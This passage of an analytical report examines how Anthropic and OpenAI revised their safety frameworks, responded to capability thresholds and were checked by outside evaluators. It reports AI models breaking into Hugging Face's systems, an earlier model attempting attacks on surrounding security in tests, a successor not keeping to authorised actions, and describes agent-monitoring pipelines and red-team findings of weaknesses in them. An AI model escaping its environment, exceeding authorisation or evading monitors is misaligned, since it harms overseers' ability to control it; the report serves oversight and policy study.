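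Crossing the threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic already had the required security, and would also have needed to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. It published a report on much the same subject that day. The next threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, was far more demanding because it required security against state-level attackers. Anthropic dropped that requirement less than nine months before declaring that the threshold's successor had been met.

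### New wording for two thresholds

The acceleration threshold used to include a number, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute in one year. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, by multiplying yearly growth factors of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. Fitting two years of such progress into one would mean a gain of 35², or about 1,200-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000.

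Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years' progress in one but dropped the calculation. Readers pointed out that the idea could mean either that AI was improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and said the substance had not significantly changed. That is fair, because the older calculation also measured the progress of models. But the company also ruled out a doubling of researchers' output, which was the easier meaning to satisfy.

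By version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic had also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline. This was a week before the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the updated threshold among the changes since February.

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3, on 26 May, explaining in its log only that the change would "better track the threat model of concern". The revision lowered the damage the weapons must be capable of, from far beyond that of COVID-19 in version 3.0 to comparable with it. But the model must now help design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, which is harder than helping to create or obtain one and deploy it. A model might therefore be closer to the new threshold than to the old one, or further away. Anthropic didn't state in the log entry how close any model was, although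 it made its Mythos-class models generally available the following month.

Some revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside reviews.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI previously said that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new framework allows it to release a model rated High if the safeguards are sufficient. The change partly corrected a method of judging safeguards that OpenAI now calls flawed. The company used to repeat its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, which shows whether a model refuses a straightforward question but not whether a determined user can get round the refusal.

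It also removed persuasion, the danger that a model might manipulate people on a large scale, for example to swing an election. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions lay with society as a whole. It would rely instead on rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that removing persuasion was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought the removal reasonable because the danger is vague and hard to test before release.

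The removal follows from OpenAI's criteria, but the company introduced those criteria in the same revision. A manipulated election would not usually meet OpenAI's high bar for severe harm. OpenAI has since included a related danger, "harmful manipulation", in its legal compliance document.

OpenAI also weakened other promises. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised it for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, although he was happy overall to see an update. OpenAI had also promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but it now seeks outside evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants it. The analyst who compared the two frameworks called this "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

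The company wrote at the time that its models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that models that could would arrive soon. Three months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology.

Neither company needed an outsider's consent for any of these changes, or gave the public advance notice of them.

| Revision | Who could approve it | Public notice | How close models were |
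|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Published on the day it took effect | Hard to rule out at the entry-level research threshold |
| Anthropic, automated research (3.1) | The same | Logged on the day it took effect | Below the acceleration threshold, by Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (3.3) | The same | Logged on the day it took effect | Not stated in the log |
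| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or his delegate, subject to reversal by the board | Published on the date of the new text | Three months before the first High rating in biology |

OpenAI's approval rule is the one in its new text. Anthropic promised in its earlier policy to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the day they take effect.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework while its models are near or past the thresholds. Much of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

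### Honest limits or broken trust

Researchers at GovAI at first disliked version 3.0 but came to support it on balance. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause if necessary, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and disclose more. They preferred the last option because they thought it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it would not keep.

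This is a good argument against pretending, but it doesn't show the old promise was worthless. A company that would keep a promise to pause only one time in five would probably pause even less often without the promise. GovAI also accepts that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause less of an outcry than a broken pledge. If other companies copy Anthropic, they may drop their promises without publishing risk reports like Anthropic's.

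Critics think revision makes the promises nearly meaningless. Marcus took OpenAI's changes as a sign that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone", and Calvin lists the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitments among his reasons for distrusting the company. Amodei defends the changes as necessary flexibility and points to costly decisions, such as using biology filters so strict that competitors advertise their own as more permissive. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will accept costs for safety, but they don't show that its policy can force it to.

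A revisable pledge can still bind a company, so the critics go too far if they mean that it never does. Anthropic's precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4, for example, followed a rule in its policy at the time. But those protections still allowed the release. The promise that would have stopped training was removed before the company had to keep it, so the record supports the critics on the most demanding commitments.

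Anthropic has made progress on some of the voluntary goals that partly replaced the old pledge. One goal, which the company both set and judged itself, was to build an automated system for finding ways round its biology filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed this goal in October, almost three months early.

A developer can still change its published framework even where the law holds it to that framework. A drafter could make this harder by promising that any loosening will take effect only after ninety days and will not apply to models already in testing. But loosening can be hard to identify, because a change like the one to the novel-weapons threshold may loosen a framework in some ways and tighten it in others. The developer could therefore apply the delay to any change that might exempt an existing model from a safeguard. Changes that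 only make the framework stricter could still take effect at once. These might include the update that Anthropic was considering in November, which would aim to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

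## What developers did after thresholds were crossed

A developer can keep its pledge without doing anything while its models stay well below every threshold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models no longer do, and four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how the two companies responded. Astra is the only case in which a developer concluded from a model's own test results that the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed one. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and Anthropic announced its latest delay three weeks after a determination based partly on a forecast.

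| | Claude Opus 4 | Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Biology tests and a trial with volunteers | Hacking tests and expert assessments | Internal alignment tests | Forecasts and the pace of research, for the threshold; none published for the delay |
| Determination | None, but Anthropic could not rule out a crossing | "Cannot rule out" on 7 August 2026, Critical on 1 September | None published | Automated-research threshold met, 10 November 2026 |
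| Response pledged | Filters and stronger security | A halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards, which must cover development and release | Proof that safeguards withstand the behaviour, if the model is High or Critical | Security research, logging, alignment checks and a reviewed risk report |
| Response given | Filters and stronger security | Paused work, wider monitoring, limited access | Release shelved | Training delayed, general releases paused, a 14-day wait |
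| Time taken | In place at release | 27 days from warning to release | Open-ended | At least six weeks |
| Cost | Blocked some legitimate biology | Delayed research, and roughly 20% more computing on monitored work | A release planned for October | Six weeks of training time and more than 100 staff moved |
| What ended it | Nothing so far | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient | No announced end | Anthropic's own judgement, due in January |

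### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when its policy still required the company to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise. The relevant threshold covered models that significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons such as biological ones.

In one of Anthropic's trials, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Acquiring a weapon takes much more than a good plan, and Anthropic did not treat the result as proof that the model had crossed the threshold. But it could no longer rule that out, so the rule applied.

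Anthropic had both parts of its pledged response in place when it released the model. Filters checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material. Stronger security protected the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them, which would slow a thief and give staff more time to notice the theft.

Anthropic acted as a developer with a threshold pledge is supposed to. It knew which safeguards it would need, built them in time and activated them without waiting to be certain they were required. Its compliance is slightly less impressive than it looks, because that same month it had narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

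Legitimate biologists bear much of the burden of such filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's generally available model in November 2026, still blocked most biology research tasks and passed those requests to an older model. In early testing, it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says its safeguards are equally robust. If that is right, and users made similar requests to both versions, about 40% of the earlier blocks added no protection.

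Nothing has ended this response. Anthropic's current policy promises to keep its biology protections or improve them.

### OpenAI's warning about Astra

Two events led OpenAI to change how it developed Astra. In July 2026, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI immediately began to stop risky work. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity.

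OpenAI published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent that takes actions on its own. It also said that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model.

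Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. But the framework's promise to halt applies only once a model has reached the Critical level, although it also promises early work on safeguards. OpenAI therefore acted in line with the purpose of its pledge, and somewhat sooner than the halt clause required.

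The company stopped several kinds of work that summer, and they restarted at different times.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | One workload at a time, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the incident | After two weeks |
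| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August | As each workload met the standard; many had not by 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not stated | Still on hold on 1 September |

It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. Its framework has a rule for models that reach the Critical level but none for a break-in by a model below it. The pause, which drew the most attention, was therefore probably voluntary, while the restrictions on Astra followed more directly from the pledge.

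### What the monitoring costs

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and its most advanced training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. After the incident, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After the warning of 7 August, it also began monitoring all other use of Astra with tools.

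OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, using more computing power as the concern grows. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within thirty minutes of the system flagging a problem. If a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within thirty minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

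OpenAI estimates that the system's overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If inference takes up half of a training run's compute and OpenAI monitors all of it, the system adds about 10% to the run's total compute. The company says the overhead varies widely between workloads.

OpenAI says the stronger security also required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, so outsiders can't compare the cost with what the company would have earned from an earlier release.

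### The Critical determination

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI set out its evidence that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from twenty serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

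Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the browser's restricted environment and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These results are strong but don't quite match OpenAI's definition of the Critical level. One route to that level requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, but the published examples cover only V8, one browser and one operating system. The other requires a model to carry out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have read its definition loosely. Either way, it gave the model the stricter rating when it could have argued for the milder one.

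By then, however, the rating had little effect on the company's work. The company had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, and when it announced the rating it also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, which met the condition for ending a halt. The slowdown came before the rating, during the 25 days when the company could not rule out a crossing, so a pledge that took effect only on a formal finding would have caused no delay.

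### The limited release of Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards against malicious users and against the model itself. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters and stricter rules for risky accounts.

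To test how the model itself would behave, staff gave it the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. Astra never attempted an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted one in 56% of tests.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some agencies and businesses from legitimately fixing their own systems. The monitors could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

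Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the Astra delay may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability. Anthropic had already held back the general release of its Mythos models for several months while it strengthened their cyber safeguards. But OpenAI also slowed work inside the company, which goes further than delaying a release.

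Two months later, OpenAI offered a model built for finding and exploiting security flaws. It rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, where the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been High. CNA reports OpenAI's claims for the model:

- Its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity.
- The model helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.
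- The company has disclosed 304 critical Linux findings to the people who maintain the software, with proposed fixes.

Refusals and filters are of limited use for a product like this because customers want it to do much of what the filters would block, so OpenAI relies instead on choosing its customers. It opened the model on 5 November to selected members of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work, and planned to extend access to all approved members over the following weeks. CNA mentions no test that the model or its customers had to pass before that expansion. The Critical rating therefore led to slower, narrower access, but OpenAI does not seem to have announced a pause in the model's development.

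### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving it because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

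Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. Either the next version behaved worse, or the earlier tests had missed a tendency that both models shared. Either way, the original's good alignment results poorly predicted how its successor would behave, even though the successor's name suggests a minor update.

OpenAI has not published a determination for GPT-6.1 Astra, and it is unclear whether any written pledge required the company to withhold it. If the model was High or Critical in cybersecurity, which seems likely for a successor to Astra, the framework required OpenAI to show that its safeguards would withstand this behaviour. OpenAI may have been unable to show that, or it may have had a workable argument but chosen not to rely on it so soon after the Hugging Face incident.

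OpenAI has not said what it lost by the decision. The news that it was giving up an update came six days after Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, which made the timing awkward. OpenAI does not seem to have announced an end to the hold by the end of November.

OpenAI sold both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, the two models it had publicly rated Critical, but withheld the model that misbehaved in tests. It responded more strictly to the misbehavior even though its framework has its most explicit rules for Critical models and much vaguer ones for models that misbehave.

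### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei described steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for other companies or for a law. One was to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

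Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* from Scripps News. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until filters against misuse improve. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier, so Anthropic's customers already had its newest products.

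Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Mathur reports that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared a model for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

Such a short wait probably slows research only slightly, because staff can keep using the previous model. If a new model made research 20% faster, the work researchers do in 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they would lose a little over two days with each wait. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven. The wait may be more useful for giving staff time to examine a model before they use it to help build the next one.

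### Whether the threshold caused the delay

Anthropic had declared its threshold for automated research met on 10 November. The public record doesn't support treating the November steps, or at least the 14-day wait, as a response to that crossing, although the wait is aimed at the same danger, AI that speeds up the development of more AI.

The dates are the strongest evidence. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to better protect the model's weights from theft. That was a week before the company warned investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and two weeks before the determination. Anthropic could have expected to cross the threshold, but it had not yet declared that it had when it chose to delay.

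Amodei's explanation doesn't mention the threshold either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph, in which Amodei writes that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision, and that the company acted "proactively". Elsewhere in his essay, he calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral".

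Anthropic's policy requires a delay at this threshold only if the company is clearly ahead or all its relevant rivals are well protected. Amodei's own argument suggests that the first condition doesn't hold, since he calls six weeks substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Zinner reports that in the filing declaring the threshold met, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

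Besides the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Much of this resembles the programme in its policy, so the determination may have added urgency to work already under way. But Anthropic hasn't linked the delay, the release pause or the 14-day wait to the threshold.

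If the threshold did cause them, the response was slow. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, more than four months before Amodei's essay.

### How much the delay cost

Amodei writes that holding models back from internal use and from customers has led to "costly delays". If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic also diverted some of its senior engineers' time from work on stronger models.

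*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7%, but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes. The rise is therefore weak evidence about what the delay will cost.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that there may have been no real delay. Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and already been planning to use its computing power for their later training. Outsiders can't rule this out because they never saw the original schedule. But a false statement in a share prospectus can have legal consequences, and even Tech Trenches believes that something in the schedule changed.

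Anthropic will also decide when the delay ends. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". None of these accounts gives a measurable standard for satisfactory progress.

### Required steps and voluntary ones

| Step | Did a written pledge require it? |
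|---|---|
| Filters and security for Claude Opus 4 | Yes, once Anthropic could not rule out a crossing |
| Pausing Astra work below the new security standard | Largely, although the halt clause applies only at the Critical level |
| Safeguards for Astra before release | Yes |
| The two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Probably not, because the framework has no rule for such incidents |
| Limiting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers | In part: the framework requires sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI chose this one |
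| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear without a published rating |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and release pause | No, as far as the published reasons show |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No |

Most of the steps that the pledges clearly required allowed the developer to release its product. Several of the more drastic steps were voluntary or only loosely connected with the pledges' wording. The pledges still helped developers prepare. Anthropic had filters ready for Claude Opus 4 because its policy specified what staff would need. OpenAI published its warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion and began restricting work at once, partly because it had already named the danger and listed responses to it.

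OpenAI left some runs unmonitored even though the models could use tools, and it extended its monitoring to them only after a real break-in, the Hugging Face incident. No threshold in its framework had prompted it to cover those runs earlier. A pledge seems to speed up the response to dangers its drafters foresaw, but it may do little about others.

The cases are weaker evidence that a pledge can make a company do something it would rather not do. OpenAI had strong reasons to tighten security after the incident, with or without a framework. Nolan notes that Anthropic made its announcement while facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that several of Anthropic's earlier safety decisions were expensive, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the company to make some of them.

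Voluntary steps can also go further than a company would commit to in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. The November steps went modestly beyond that. But nobody can hold Anthropic to them. It could begin pretraining on January 1, or drop the 14-day wait after one model, without breaking its written policy.

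In all four cases, the developer's leaders presented the restraint as their own decision. A clearer test would be a case where leaders openly wanted to go ahead and the pledge stopped them.

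## How outsiders check the claims

Most of what the public knows about those four cases comes from the developers. OpenAI announced how long it had paused its training runs, and Anthropic announced that work on its next model would start late. Outsiders have done much more to check whether a model can do something dangerous, and whether the remaining risk is as low as the developer argues, than to check whether the developer carried out the response it promised.

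### Capabilities, arguments and responses

Capabilities are the easiest to check, because the evaluator mainly needs the model, a set of tasks and some computing power. Anthropic says METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have all tested its models. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026 and published summaries of its findings.

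SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, helps developers build their tests. It helped write several of the automated tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, including long virology tasks, according to *SecureBio*, an online profile of the organisation. Specialists can make such tests more realistic, but their involvement doesn't show that the developer ran the tests well or read the results correctly.

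A reviewer checks a risk argument by reading the developer's risk report and judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR does most of this work in public. It published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them between October 2025 and November 2026. SecureBio does narrower reviews for Anthropic.

The claim outsiders check least often is that a developer carried out its pledged response. Customers can see whether a model is on sale and can try to get past its filters, but they can't see whether a training run stopped, whether monitors covered every run, or how well the company protects the model's weights. METR has come closest to checking such things by attacking the safeguards. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. Such tests show whether a safeguard works, but not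 whether the developer used it whenever its pledge required it.

Anthropic promises to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that a risk report came out on time and reached the board, without checking whether its conclusion was right.

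The third question is harder to answer, partly because the evidence is spread over weeks of work and the developer keeps all of it. An outside laboratory can repeat the imaginary developer's trial with new volunteers. But to check the promise about filters, it would have to find out who the hired attackers were, how hard they tried, and whether the filters on the released product are the ones they attacked.

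### The terms of a check

An evaluator that sees only released models will miss the ones a company uses for its own research, which may be months ahead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents used inside companies. That access included the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning they write before answering.

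The time outside reviewers have varies widely. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the version it assessed nine days before publication. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They focused on a single week in July, which was sensible with so little time, but six days would not be enough to judge a company's safety practices as a whole.

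An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for this work, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. It can afford to refuse payment because it has other funding, including commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026.

The terms on publication probably matter most to the public. A developer may have the right to block the whole report, the right to redact parts of it, or no control over it. If it can redact, readers also need to know whether it did. Suppose an evaluator finds ten problems and the developer removes the worst three. Unless the evaluator can say that the missing material would make its conclusion more worrying, readers see only the seven milder problems and may be more misled than if there had been no check.

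METR opens some reports with a statement about redactions. In both the *Frontier Risk Report* and the Hugging Face investigation, it said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not.

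### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the clearest example of an outsider finding a developer's argument too weak. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the risk from automated research was very low.

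The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would therefore have produced the same unanimous result whether all 16 people put the chance at 45% or at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

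Five of the 16 respondents at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It also objected that Anthropic had followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, in a way that understated the risk, but nobody asked them to clarify their answers.

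The survey's wording may have pushed in the same direction. It described the survey to staff as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

METR marked itself "uncertain" about whether a lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields. METR thought this was likely right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

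Anthropic gave METR some private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. This lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for METR to accept the conclusion without outside evidence. Some of that outside evidence came from months of public use, which a reviewer assessing a model before release wouldn't have. METR says that if it had only Anthropic's material, it would probably have asked for much more information, and treated some of the flaws as critical if Anthropic couldn't supply it.

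The review ran from 6 March to 8 May. Anthropic had the right to redact it and, because the process was still a pilot, to veto its publication, but did neither. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

METR published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's report as it stood and one that took account of small changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was to make clear that one of the 16 respondents had never directly answered the key question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. METR was still waiting for the revised report when it published its review. The changes would correct how Anthropic presented the survey but couldn't fix the survey's size, answer options or framing, and METR kept those criticisms in both versions.

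The later changes were larger. METR had recommended tracking leading indicators of progress, and by August Anthropic had at least one, which METR used to calculate its figure of 1.97 for acceleration. The August report also dealt directly with the pace of research. It's hard to tell how much METR influenced these changes, because Anthropic's threshold already covered acceleration before the review was published. Anthropic shared the private version of its August report with METR, so METR kept its access despite its criticism.

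### The pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its internal systems for monitoring AI agents. CNA reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring.

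OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose whether it had done so. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

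The need to keep security flaws secret until the company has fixed them justifies a delay in publishing the details, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't say whether OpenAI had removed anything. METR did have the right to say this in its Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI the same summer, so the terms seem to depend on what the parties negotiate for each project. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

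### Employee-level access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its systems comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA reports that the six have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

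UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could matter as much as the formal access, because outsiders often don't know which documents to ask for.

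Anthropic is building a three-tier system for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a specialist in biology, an area where Anthropic has two thresholds. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

| | Review of the February report | Pilot at OpenAI | METR team at Anthropic |
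|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One risk argument | Monitoring of internal AI agents | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| People | A small METR team | Two researchers | Six METR employees |
| Time | About two months | Three weeks | Continuing from October 2026 |
| Access | Private documents and answers from staff | Internal code, documentation and some staff | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
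| Developer's control over publication | Redactions and a veto, neither used | Broad summary only, with redactions | Redactions in limited categories |
| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes | No | Yes, and they can dispute them |

Anthropic's terms are clearly the best of the three, but they don't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's study of the company's pace of research came out three weeks after the announcement with heavy redactions, though METR could at least tell readers about them. So far, employee-level access has helped METR learn more than it has helped anyone else check the evidence.

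Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its authority, because a bank inspector works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its criticism.

### When Anthropic must seek a review

The METR team's arrangement is separate from the external reviews that Anthropic's written policy requires for heavily redacted reports on models past the automated-research threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is too heavily redacted. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version hides something important.

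Anthropic itself decides whether a model is past the threshold. In August it said none was, so this rule didn't require it to have METR review that month's report. The rule may still not apply, because it refers to individual models and the November declaration was based on a forecast. But Anthropic's separate list of plans for this threshold includes risk reports with at least one external reviewer, which suggests the next report should have one anyway.

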